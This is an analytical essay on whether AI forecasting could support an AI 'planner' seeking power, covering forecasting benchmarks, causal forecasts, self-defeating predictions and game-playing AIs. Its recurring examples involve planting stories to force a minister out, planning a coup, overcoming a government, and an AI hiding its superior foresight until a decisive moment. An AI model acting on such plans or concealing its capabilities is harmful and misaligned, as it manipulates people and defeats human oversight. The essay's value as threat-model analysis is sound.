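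### Old forecasts, easy questions and copied prices

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* (July 2026) objects that ForecastBench compares steadily improving machines with forecasts that a group of superforecasters made once, in July 2024. The criticism is fair, and the institute concedes most of it, but Metaculus's comparison doesn't have this problem and also found near-parity. Good Judgment also says the Metaculus Pros beat the machines "by a large margin" in every competition, which describes the 2025 results well but not the 2026 results.

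Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their predictions. Its forecasters normally argue with each other and revise, and the company cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. Nobody has fully answered this objection. Both tests take the median of many people's forecasts, which gives the humans the benefit of averaging but not of a colleague who points out that they have misread the question. A team that discusses its forecasts might still beat the bots.

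The third complaint is that many of the questions are easy or trivial. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the hottest July on record, both of which have plenty of data behind them. Easy questions also hide differences between good and excellent forecasters. If an event's true probability is 97%, a forecaster who says 94% has an expected Brier score only 0.0009 worse than one who says 97%. If the true probability is 70%, a forecaster who says 55% does worse by 0.0225, or 25 times as much. On about half of ForecastBench's market questions, the market price is within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%.

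The most serious objection is that the models may be copying human forecasts. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for each market question, which is itself a forecast by people with money or reputation at stake. The institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown.

In *The Copier Line*, a forum post with published code, Dominus (2026) used ForecastBench's scoring rule to measure how much entries improve on the market price. The rule subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on each market question, so anyone who submits the market price on the day forecasts are due scores exactly 0. Negative scores are better. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market.

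Two entries scored better than the market by a margin that would look convincing if they were the only ones tested. The superforecasters scored −0.0173 and Cassi's system −0.0220. But Dominus calculates that chance alone would produce about two such results in 527 tests, and after correcting for this, no entry demonstrably beat the market. The case for these two is somewhat stronger because other people had singled them out before the analysis, so they were not chosen for their scores in it.

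The comparison is a little harsher than Dominus's summary suggests. It uses the price on the due date, but the forecasters' instructions gave a price that was ten days older and slightly less accurate. Some entries that lost narrowly to the newer price may have been more accurate than the older one.

Most systems do seem to copy the market price. ForecastBench tests some basic models, without search tools, on the same questions with and without that price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, these models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. So nearly all of their apparent skill came from the market, and their adjustments to the price lowered their scores.

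The charge of copying market prices is weaker against Cassi. A system that only copied the market price couldn't beat it, so if Cassi's advantage over the market is real, its system must be adding something. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them explained a forecast by saying that the market's 36% seemed about right. But the scores don't show that Cassi's system is better than the superforecasters. Its lead over them is 0.0047, and the confidence interval for its own score is much wider than that, running from −0.0403 to −0.0055. The superforecasters' score is also based on only 57 resolved questions.

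If an AI system needs prediction-market prices to forecast well, that matters more for a planner than it does in a tournament. A market might exist on whether a minister will resign this year, but there won't be one on whether she would resign if a particular story appeared next Tuesday, because the planner is keeping the story secret. Such a system would be least useful for the plans that depend most on surprise.

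In another test cited by Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. By Good Judgment's account, the AI was about as accurate as the market and, according to its written reasoning, relied heavily on trackers of market prices. Before the rate cut of September 2025, the superforecasters held the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. This gap is weak evidence of better judgement, because forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064 when the event happens. If the Fed had left rates alone, the superforecasters would have received the worst possible score of 1. Good Judgment also says that they have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be stronger evidence.

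### Parity is not superiority

In a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI as a normal technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at geopolitical forecasting, especially humans who work in teams and have simple automated tools.

The 2026 results are consistent with this prediction. If people are already close to the lowest possible error, as the essay holds, AI should reach their level and then stop improving. But the results so far would look the same if AI were about to overtake them. Alexander calls the prediction a great test case. If AI levels off at the standard of the best humans, there may be something special about that standard, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too. If AI goes far beyond it, people should expect the same in other skills. In July 2026 he expected the answer to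 start becoming clear within a year and to be decisive within two.

To refute the prediction, an AI would have to beat a team of human forecasters who discuss the questions and update their forecasts. Both sides would forecast the same new geopolitical questions at the same time, without seeing each other's answers. The AI would have to win by a margin agreed in advance, and do so again on a second set of questions.

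Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how large a margin "meaningfully" requires. One reasonable choice is the superforecasters' advantage over the market on ForecastBench, about 0.017 in Brier score. If that advantage is enough to make superforecasters worth paying for, it would be hard to call a machine that beats them by the same amount their equal.

The test would also have to be large. With 99 questions, Metaculus's spring comparison had a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. At the same variability, reducing that to 1 point would take about 1,300 questions. The 99 questions covered topics from sport to space, and 1,300 separate questions on elections and wars alone would take much longer to collect.

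The prediction may also be hard to test. Human forecasters already use AI for research. If the human team may consult an AI forecaster, it can copy the AI's answers and never fall far behind, which makes the prediction nearly impossible to refute. The words "simple automated tools" seem to exclude this, but it will get harder to tell which tools count as simple. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they aren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration. If an AI won only because its probabilities were better calibrated, they could call the difference minor, even though it would still help a planner.

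Researchers can also check for room to improve by measuring how much the AI and the human team disagree. If both are close to the lowest possible error, they have to give nearly the same probabilities. If one says 60% and the other 80%, their two Brier scores will on average be at least 0.01 worse than the best possible, whatever the true probability is given all the information the two sides have. Frequent disagreements of that size would show that forecasts could still improve, even if the two sides had identical scores. Researchers could calculate this before any question resolved.

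Parity would already be useful to a planner because machine forecasts are so cheap. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, the Hindustan Times reports. A plan with ten steps that can each go two ways has about a thousand branching points. At the $8 Alexander paid, a system could put a probability on all of them for roughly $8,000. Whether those probabilities would be any good is less clear, because they are conditional forecasts, on which AI systems did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. (Cassi says it is confident in its own, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*.)

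Narayanan and Kapoor's matching prediction about persuasion covers only getting people to act against their own interests. They stress that condition because participants in the usual experiments give up little or nothing. In one evaluation, people only had to say whether they believed a claim or, at most, donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do anyway. The forecasting results are weak evidence about this prediction because forecasters are limited by the randomness of events and the available information, while persuaders are limited by what the listener is willing to do. Human ability could be much closer to one limit than to the other.

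### How far ahead

All the comparisons so far involve events weeks or months away, while plans to seize or keep power may take years. The Cup's questions resolve within about four months, and those in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved between January and May.

A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, measured how accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. Superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't about as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

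Better forecasting could multiply the horizon by five or add a fixed 240 days, and the result fits both patterns equally well. A machine that surpassed superforecasters by as much as they surpass ordinary people could forecast about four years ahead under the first pattern, but only about 540 days ahead under the second. Forecasts of chaotic systems follow the second pattern. Two points can't settle which pattern holds for politics, and the answer greatly affects how much foresight a superintelligence could have.

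Success at forecasting a few months ahead may also depend on predicting that little will change, a habit that fails over longer periods. Metaculus tells its bots to favour the status quo, which is good advice when little time is left. If a political arrangement has a 2% chance of breaking down each month, it has a 94% chance of lasting three months but only a 9% chance of lasting ten years. A forecaster looking that far ahead has to predict when the arrangement will change and what will replace it.

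Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge in forecasting years ahead, although AI forecasters haven't been around long enough to test this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) lists long-range forecasting among the field's unsolved problems, since researchers don't want to wait fifty years for a result. The only encouraging evidence it mentions is a study of 25-year forecasts made by humans.

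To avoid waiting for events to happen, developers already test their systems on past ones. They give a system a snapshot of old data, ask it about events that have since happened, and repeat the test with different instructions. A human forecaster couldn't repeat the test without remembering the answers. But an LLM may also have learned the answers, because its training data includes text written after the events. Alexander's ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then ask it to forecast them.

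According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. He counts among their failures a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts told him that the errors may amount to a single mistake, since all AI abilities tend to improve together. Others suspect that starting from a historical base rate and adjusting slightly, which works well for other subjects, is the wrong way to forecast AI.

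If they are right, forecasting would be a poor way to plan a takeover, because there is no useful base rate for an AI seizing power. All forecasters are least tested on unprecedented events. Alexander had a similar doubt when two AI systems gave chances of 1% and 2.2% for a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which his own movement was working towards. He decided that the question was probably outside what the systems are good at, and admitted that he had rejected their advice the first time it really challenged him.

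Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces a competition, open to AI systems, on about 35 questions that will resolve by the end of 2027. Entrants will forecast events up to about a year ahead, a few times further than in the Cup.

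## Predicting how people respond to an action, or to being predicted

Participants in forecasting tournaments predict events without intervening in them. A planner needs to predict how its own action would change the outcome. For example, a system trying to get a law repealed gains little from an estimate that the minister who opposes repeal has a 12% chance of resigning. It needs to estimate whether planting a damaging story about her would raise that chance to 13% or to 60%, and whether she would behave differently if she realised that someone had predicted her reaction.

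### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event given that another occurs. A causal forecast is the probability of an event if someone deliberately brings about another. The two can be far apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose a researcher has records of 1,000 ministers:

| | Number | Number with a damaging story | Resign if there is a story | Resign if there is none |
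|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in trouble | 200 | 120 | 50% | 40% |
| Secure | 800 | 40 | 10% | 5% |

Of the 160 ministers with a damaging story about them, 64 resign, so the conditional forecast is 40%. Of the other 840, 70 resign, or about 8%. This 32-point gap overstates the effect of a story, because newspapers mostly print such stories about ministers who are already in trouble, many of whom would resign anyway. If someone planted a story about every minister, 180 of the 1,000 would resign, and if nobody printed any, 120 would. On average, a story adds 6 percentage points to the chance of resignation.

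In symbols, where $Y$ is a resignation, $X$ is a story and $z$ is the minister's situation (in trouble or secure),

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z \mid X), \qquad P(Y \mid \text{do}(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z)$$

The "do" means someone causes $X$ instead of waiting for it to happen. The conditional forecast weights the two situations by how common they are among ministers with stories, which gives 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.40. The causal forecast weights them by how common they are among all ministers, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

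This correction works only if the records include everything that affects both the stories and the resignations. If party managers leak stories about ministers they have already decided to remove, and nobody records that, the corrected figure will still be too high. The records also describe stories that journalists found themselves, and a planted story may have a different effect, especially if someone traces it to its source.

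According to Astral Codex Ten, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute think an AI could build causal forecasts from many conditional ones by adding more variables, such as the state of the economy or the size of the government's majority. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for a machine. At least one company already tries something like this, but no studies show how well it works.

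The method can only correct for causes that the forecaster thinks to include, and including the wrong ones makes the forecast worse. For example, if a news story forces a minister out of office by turning her colleagues against her, a forecast that holds her colleagues' support fixed will miss most of the story's effect.

### Replaying the same world

When the institute tested AI systems in about 2025, they did significantly worse even on ordinary conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that they seemed not to fully understand the concept. In 2026, the experts it spoke to thought AIs were still worse than the top superforecasters at these questions, but wouldn't guess how AIs compared with the average smart person. They expected AIs to improve gradually rather than suddenly, and expected a better measurement within a few months.

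Causal forecasts are harder to test. If a planner plants a story and the minister resigns, nobody can go back and see whether she would have resigned without it. A computer game doesn't have this problem. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, used Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which computer-controlled civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. Their test of causal forecasting works like this:

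1. They stop a game at turn 60 and produce a report on every civilization's cities, technology, money and history.
2. They copy the saved game and change one thing in the copy. In one version they switch a civilization's government to a republic, and in another they add 500 gold to its treasury.
3. They continue the changed game and record what happens.
4. They ask a language model about the future, for instance whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The model answers once without knowing about the change and once after learning of it.
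5. They score both answers against the changed game.

All nine models tested did better on average when given information about the change. The improvement was between 0.029 and 0.057 for the new government and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold, so the models could partly predict the effects of the changes.

As a control, Lee and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a placebo condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score was 0.165, close to the 0.169 it got with no condition. With the real change of government, its score worsened to 0.360. They take this contrast as evidence that the model was responding to the content of the change and not just to the word "if". That seems right, but the model responded badly, since always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The score of 0.360 is compatible with the improvements above if the change of government upset the game so much that forecasts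 made without knowing about it would have done even worse. In that case, the model's forecasts moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough.

The game was hard to predict even when nobody interfered with it. The nine models averaged a Brier score of 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead. For events 150 turns ahead, the average was 0.287, again worse than always answering 50%. The models dated from 2025, and much stronger ones now exist.

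Lee and colleagues describe the causal tests as demonstrations, and two gaps matter for a planner. The team hasn't yet released the part of the benchmark that would measure ordinary conditional forecasts across many games, so the results can't show whether models confuse "ministers with damaging stories often resign" with "a damaging story will make this minister resign". The computer players also follow fixed rules, so they can't discover that someone edited the saved game or retaliate.

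### When a published forecast can still be right

People can respond to a forecast as well as to an action. If a pollster announces that turnout will be high, some people may decide that their votes aren't needed and stay at home. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and a paper on election polls by Herbert Simon from the same year showed that a published forecast can still be correct when the people it describes read it and respond.

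Suppose turnout would be 60% if nobody published a forecast, and that once someone does,

$$\text{turnout} = 0.8 - 0.5 \times \text{forecast}$$

If publishing a turnout forecast of $f$ leads to turnout of $0.8 - 0.5f$, then a forecast of 60% produces turnout of 50%, and a forecast of 50% produces 55%. The pollster can still be right by publishing a forecast that equals the turnout it produces. Solving $f = 0.8 - 0.5f$ gives 53.3%.

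A number like this exists in many other cases too. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) summarises the 1954 argument as $p = R(P)$, where $P$ is the published forecast, $p$ is the outcome and $R$ is the public's reaction. If $R$ is continuous (a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome) and the outcome stays within limits, at least one forecast must come true. For example, a turnout forecast of 0% can't be too high and one of 100% can't be too low, so as the forecast rises smoothly from 0% to 100%, it must match the outcome at some point. For problems with several variables, both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology.

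The theorem proves only that a correct forecast exists. To find it, the forecaster has to know the reaction $R$, including how many people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that each level of belief has its own correct forecast, and that forecasters may never find the right one.

If the reaction isn't continuous, there may be no correct forecast. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) describes a two-way election in which some of a candidate's supporters switch sides if a forecast says he will win. Suppose he would get 52% of the vote without a published forecast, but would lose 4 points if a forecast put him above 50%. He then gets 48% after any forecast above 50%, and 52% after any other forecast, so the pollster can't publish a correct vote share or even name the winner. A correct forecast is possible if few enough supporters switch. For example,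 if he would lose only 1 point, he gets 51% after a forecast of 51%.

In a large electorate, voters probably wouldn't all react when the forecast crosses exactly 50%. If their combined reaction is steep but smooth, a correct forecast exists again, but it is so close to 50% that it gives almost no indication of who will win. Sudden jumps are more plausible when the outcome depends on one person's decision, such as whether to resign.

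A smooth reaction doesn't guarantee that a correct public forecast exists when the forecast has to be right about probabilities. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the 1954 work to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

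### Secret forecasts

A planner usually has no reason to publish its predictions. Voters can't react to a number they never see, so a pollster who doesn't publish can correctly expect 60% turnout in the first example and a 52% vote share in the second without knowing the reaction $R$.

A forecast is harder to keep secret once the planner acts on it. In Scriven's example, an insurance agent sees a driver's terrible record and refuses to cover him. The driver can work out the agent's unstated prediction, and may prove it wrong by driving more carefully. Similarly, if the minister notices that someone has started to court her likely successor, she learns the forecast from that.

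A planner would sometimes do better to publish a forecast than to keep it private. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, from "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. In his model, a public forecast that everyone believes can be correct in a group of trackers even when no correct private forecast is possible. The minister's ten colleagues are trackers, because each will defend her only if they expect most of the others to. If they all believe a forecast that they will defend her, it comes true. The forecaster needs credibility more than insight here, because the forecast is mostly causing the outcome.

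### Models that change their own data

The same problem arises when an organisation uses a machine-learning model to make decisions about people. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on data affected by the last one. Perdomo and colleagues named and analysed this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

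Banks and websites commonly deal with changing data by retraining. They use a model, collect new data, fit a new model to it, and repeat. In the turnout example, a pollster could retrain by publishing each election's turnout as the next forecast. Starting at 60%, the forecasts would then be 50%, 55%, 52.5%, 53.75% and so on. The error halves each time, and the forecasts settle at 53.3%.

That is a stable point, meaning a model that is already the best fit to the data it produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. If $\theta$ (theta) stands for the model's settings and $D(\theta)$ for the data that people generate once the model is in use, a stable model satisfies

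$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\left[\text{loss}(z, \theta)\right]$$

The right-hand side means "the settings with the lowest average error on data from the stable model".

Retraining doesn't always reach such a point. Suppose people react more strongly, so that turnout is 1.1 − 1.2 × forecast for any forecast between 10% and 90%. A forecast of 50% would still come true. But if a pollster starts at 55% and publishes each turnout as the next forecast, turnout lands further from 50% each time, at 44%, then 57%, then 41%.

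When the forecast is a single number scored by squared error, as here, retraining converges if any change in the forecast moves the outcome by a smaller amount. In general, according to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), the data must not be too sensitive to the model, compared with how sharply the model's error grows as its settings move away from the best ones. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes extensions of such results to several organisations retraining at once, and to AI models trained on their own output, which converge if that output makes up a small enough share of the new training data.

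A stable forecast isn't necessarily the most accurate one. Suppose the pollster doesn't know how people will react. They are equally likely to ignore the forecast, so that turnout is 80%, or to react strongly, so that turnout is 80% minus the forecast. If the pollster publishes 53.3%, turnout will be either 80% or 26.7%. The average is 53.3%, so retraining would leave the forecast unchanged. But if the pollster published 48%, turnout would be either 80% or 32%, and the average squared error would fall from 0.071 to 0.064. A lower forecast gives people less to react to, which makes turnout easier to predict.

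This best forecast is deliberately biased, since turnout after it averages 56%. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) finds the same trade-off when policymakers act on a forecast. A forecaster who knows exactly how policymakers will react can fully correct for their reaction, but one who is unsure does better by accepting some bias.

The theory of performative prediction is useful to a planner mainly when the planner can try many times and each mistake does little harm. A social media company can retrain its model every week, but someone planning a coup gets one attempt. The theory's convergence results also assume that people react fairly mildly to the model. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the theory assumes people's behaviour changes smoothly with the model, and doesn't derive that behaviour from what they want. That leaves out people whose main aim is to prove the prediction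 wrong.

### A person determined to defy prediction

Scriven's main argument is about people he calls "contrapredictive", who care more about surprising the predictor than about the difference between their best and worst options. He thinks such people are common in business, love, war and card games.

Suppose the minister can resign or stay, and above all wants to do whatever the system doesn't expect. She also knows everything the system knows about her, and has time to work out what follows from it. Scriven argues by contradiction:

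1. Suppose the system's information correctly implies that she will resign.
2. She has the same information, so she can work out that the system predicts her resignation.
3. She wants to defy it, so she stays.
4. The prediction was therefore wrong, which contradicts the first step.

The same argument works if the system predicts that she will stay. So its information implies either a false prediction or no prediction. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because she never needed to hear it. Adding the fact that she is contrapredictive doesn't help either, because she knows that the system has this fact.

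This conclusion has exceptions. Scriven accepts that many people are perfectly predictable because they have no wish to defy anyone. When a contrapredictive person has many options, one can also be fairly confident that she won't choose a particular one, though this is rarely useful to know. She can also defy only a limited number of predictors at once. Suppose she can either resign or stay, and she learns that one system predicts she will resign. A second, hidden system with access to that prediction can correctly predict that she will stay. A planner could exploit this by letting her discover a decoy forecast.

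When the predictor is a highly capable AI, the weakest assumption is that the minister knows what the AI knows. Scriven says that a predictor with secret information can succeed, and that an insight into the data can be as useful as new data. He advises the predictor to save a secret advantage until the gain is very large, because each use risks revealing it. An AI that followed this advice would have an unremarkable record until the decisive moment, so people could not rely on that record to notice its superior foresight beforehand. The minister's best defence against a predictor she can't match is to toss a coin, which requires no knowledge of the predictor.

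### Who has time to finish

In their 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson accept that the minister and the system could have the same facts and make no errors. They object that the argument also requires both to finish their calculations, and that this may be impossible.

To predict the minister, the system has to work out her reasoning, which includes her attempt to predict the system. The more calculation either one does, the more the other has to do. Suppose the system needs one hour more than she has, and she needs at least as many hours as the system uses. Then they can't both finish, however many hours each has. If she has ten hours and the system has eleven, the system finishes and she doesn't, so she never learns the prediction and can't deliberately defy it. If the system has ten hours and she has eleven, the system runs out of time and has to guess.

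Lewis and Richardson use the name "Compatibility Premise" for the assumption that the predictor and the person trying to avoid prediction can both finish their calculations, and they see no reason to accept it. Without it, there could be someone who escapes any given predictor, but there could also be a better predictor who succeeds with that person. Scriven's argument requires a person whom no possible predictor could predict.

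He might have replied that the minister could take as long as she needs to finish calculating. But the system could then have unlimited time too, and each would keep calculating in response to the other without ever finishing. Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

Their reply turns a question of principle into one of resources, which would give an advantage to an AI that thinks much faster than a human. Such an AI might still be unable to predict the minister in practice. Lewis and Richardson assumed a predictor with perfect knowledge of the facts and of the laws that govern her behaviour, because they only needed to show what was possible in principle. Real predictors know far less, and more computing time won't fill the gaps. If the system's preparations reveal its prediction, the minister can also defy it without having to calculate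 it herself.

### Opponents who learn about each other

Scriven and his critics considered a single choice. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other's behavior, even when they play each other repeatedly.

Foster and Young use matching pennies as their example. Two players, A and B, each put down a coin at the same time. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. If the prize is always a dollar, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Neither can then predict the other's next move, but each can correctly predict its probability, which is what Foster and Young mean by good prediction.

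The next version of the game has different prizes. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. The players meet every day, and each sees only what the other has played so far.

Foster and Young first suppose that the players care only about the next round. If A is confident that B will play tails, A will play tails too. If B is a good predictor, she will foresee this and play heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. So if both players are good predictors, at least one must be choosing at random, and a perfectly rational player does that only if both moves are worth exactly the same to her.

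An exact tie is almost impossible. Suppose that, based on the record so far, B expects A to play heads with a probability of 12.7%. B would be indifferent only if her preferences among the four prizes balanced exactly at that figure. Preferences can take any value within a range, but the record of play allows only a limited number of predictions on any given day, so the probability of an exact tie is zero. One of the players must therefore be predicting badly, day after day.

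The full theorem also covers players who plan ahead. It applies to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their moves. It also requires that each player's payoffs are changed once, at the start, by small random amounts that only that player knows. Whatever method the players use to learn from the record of play, at least one of them, though not necessarily both, will never learn to predict the other, even if they play forever.

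Foster and Young cite Kalai and Lehrer's earlier theorem that players do learn to predict each other if each initially gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other actually uses. But in games like this one, it is hard to think of plausible beliefs that would meet this condition, because each player would have to consider the strategies that result from the other's equally complicated reasoning.

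The theorem might not apply to an AI planner. The players in it learn only from each other's moves, whereas an AI that reads an opponent's messages might find out what the opponent wants. An outside observer may also see regularities that the players can't use. For instance, under one simple way of learning, the players' average behaviour approaches the equilibrium even though neither ever learns to predict the other's next move.

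Foster and Young's proof also assumes perfectly rational players, who never choose at random if one option is even slightly better. Their behaviour can therefore switch abruptly from one certain choice to another. Real people make mistakes, particularly when their options are nearly equal, and their probability of choosing each option tends to change more gradually. So the proof doesn't rule out learning how often a particular person will bluff, although other things may make that difficult. It is a better guide to a contest between two very capable AIs than to one between an AI and a minister.

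## Choosing moves against human players in games

In matching pennies, the game Foster and Young used, a player can avoid losing on average without predicting anything. Suppose the first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and pays 1 if they differ. If the first shows heads with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, the first player's average winnings per round are

$$(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

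When $p$ is 0.5, the first bracket is zero, so the average winnings are zero whatever the second player does. Knowing that $p$ is 0.5 and studying every earlier round would not help the second player. At any other value of $p$, a second player who learned that value could win on average.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result, the minimax value, against any opponent. In a game that favours neither side, a player who follows this strategy at least breaks even on average.

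The guarantee has a price. Against someone who shows heads 60% of the time, the 50:50 strategy still earns nothing, while always showing heads earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a round. That is exploitation, which means departing from the equilibrium strategy to profit from a predictable mistake. But if the opponent notices and switches to always showing tails, the exploiter loses 1 a round. With a chance $s$ of such a switch, the exploiter's average is

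$$0.2(1-s) - s = 0.2 - 1.2s$$

which is positive only if $s$ is below one in six. Exploiting more cautiously doesn't change this. Showing heads 75% of the time halves both the gain and the loss, so the break-even point stays where it was.

The forecast behind this exploitation is only slightly better than an uninformed guess, since predicting heads with a probability of 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Someone who always shows heads wins a single round only 60% of the time, but will be ahead after 100 rounds about 97% of the time if the opponent never adapts.

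In most games an equilibrium strategy does better than break even against people, because people make mistakes that hurt them whatever the other side does. Suppose the second player could also choose to pay 0.5 instead of showing a coin, which a sensible player would never do. Someone who did it in a tenth of rounds would lose an average of 0.05 a round to a 50:50 player, who wouldn't need to predict the mistake to gain from it.

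### The chess analogy

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how people can predict that the chess program Stockfish will win without predicting its moves, even though the rules are fully known and the moves alone decide the result. The rules allow far more possible games than anyone, including Stockfish, can examine, but a stronger player knows more about those possibilities. When Stockfish makes a move that looks strange, a human should therefore suspect that they have missed something in the position. They think that as AI acting in the real world gets smarter, its individual actions will likewise become harder to predict, while it will become easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

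People can be confident in Stockfish partly because of its intelligence and partly because it has played an enormous number of games under the same rules, from roughly equal starting positions. A big enough head start can cancel a gap in skill. In Go, a weaker player may begin with extra stones on the board. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a human professional with nine extra stones would beat virtually any opponent, human or machine. An AI system trying to overcome a government might start with no police, no courts and no control over its own electricity, and nobody knows how large a handicap that would be.

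The weaker side may also have options that the stronger one hasn't considered. A parliament, for example, can change how it votes, whereas chess players can't add rules in the middle of a game. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a superintelligence would know more about these options too, and would cause most of the surprises. That reply is plausible, but it assumes what the argument was supposed to establish, namely that skill in the real world works like a chess rating and that the machine's lead is large enough to make up for everything it lacks at the start.

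### Poker without reading the opponent

Poker players talk about reading their opponents, but the programs that first beat the best of them mostly relied on approximating an equilibrium.

Suppose that in a simplified final round of poker, the pot holds 100 and a player bets another 100 with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. An opponent who calls risks 100 to win 200. If exactly a third of these bets are bluffs, calling gains 1/3 × 200 − 2/3 × 100 = 0 on average, the same as folding. The bettor collects an average of 100 either way, so doesn't need to guess whether the opponent is suspicious or timid. With a bet of 200, the break-even share of bluffs rises to 40%, so a player who bets more than the pot can bluff more often.

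Programs find such frequencies by playing against themselves. In counterfactual regret minimization, the best-known method for poker, the program works out after each practice hand how much better its other options would have done. It then gives more probability to the options that would have gained it the most. In two-player poker, the average of its strategies over many hands approaches an equilibrium.

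In 2017, the program Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it used aggressive "overbets" that top players didn't use at the time. A program that had learned by imitating professionals probably wouldn't have played this way.

Its successor, Pluribus, won at six-player tables. The minimax guarantee doesn't cover that game, because with more than two players, one opponent's mistake can benefit another opponent at the program's expense. Self-play worked anyway, probably because poker gives players few ways to help each other.

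### Diplomacy and the need for a human model

Ni and colleagues used Diplomacy, a game in which seven players command armies through secret orders and have many ways to help each other. Only one player can win outright, but hardly anyone does so without allies. Players usually negotiate before each turn. In the version without negotiation, they can still signal their intentions through their moves, for example by supporting a neighbour's attack.

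Self-play alone doesn't teach a program to play well with people in games that involve cooperation. DORA, a program that learned from scratch by playing itself, became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but played the seven-player game badly with anyone except copies of itself. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. A complex game allows many workable conventions for cooperating, people use only a few of them, and self-play doesn't steer a program toward those few. Language is an extreme example, since programs that learned to communicate only with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English. More computing power doesn't solve this, because a program's own conventions can work well among its copies.

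Researchers at Meta therefore built human behaviour into the planning. Their best-known system is Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, designed for the version with negotiation. Its planner and that of Diplodocus, a sister system for the version without negotiation, use the same basic rule:

$$P(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

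Here $\tau(a)$ (tau) is the probability that a person would choose move $a$, according to a model trained to imitate human players. $Q(a)$ is the planner's expected score for the move, and $\lambda$ (lambda) is the weight on the penalty for departing from human play. For a given $\lambda$, the rule gives the best compromise between scoring highly and staying close to human play.

Suppose people in a certain position support their ally 90% of the time and attack it 10% of the time, and attacking would score 0.1 more than supporting. With $\lambda$ at 1, the rule gives an attack a probability of 11%, close to the human rate. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 the probability is 23%, and at 0.01 it is almost 100%. If people chose every move equally often, the rule would reduce to the quantal response formula that behavioural economists use, with $\eta$ equal to 1/$\lambda$.

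Each player's expected score depends on what the others do, so the planner applies the rule to all seven players repeatedly, updating the scores each time. Diplodocus assumes that its opponents' values of $\lambda$ range from 0.0001 to 0.1, so it expects some to play much like the imitation model and others to be more calculating. For its own move it normally uses 0.0001, which makes its choice close to the best reply to the roughly human play it expects.

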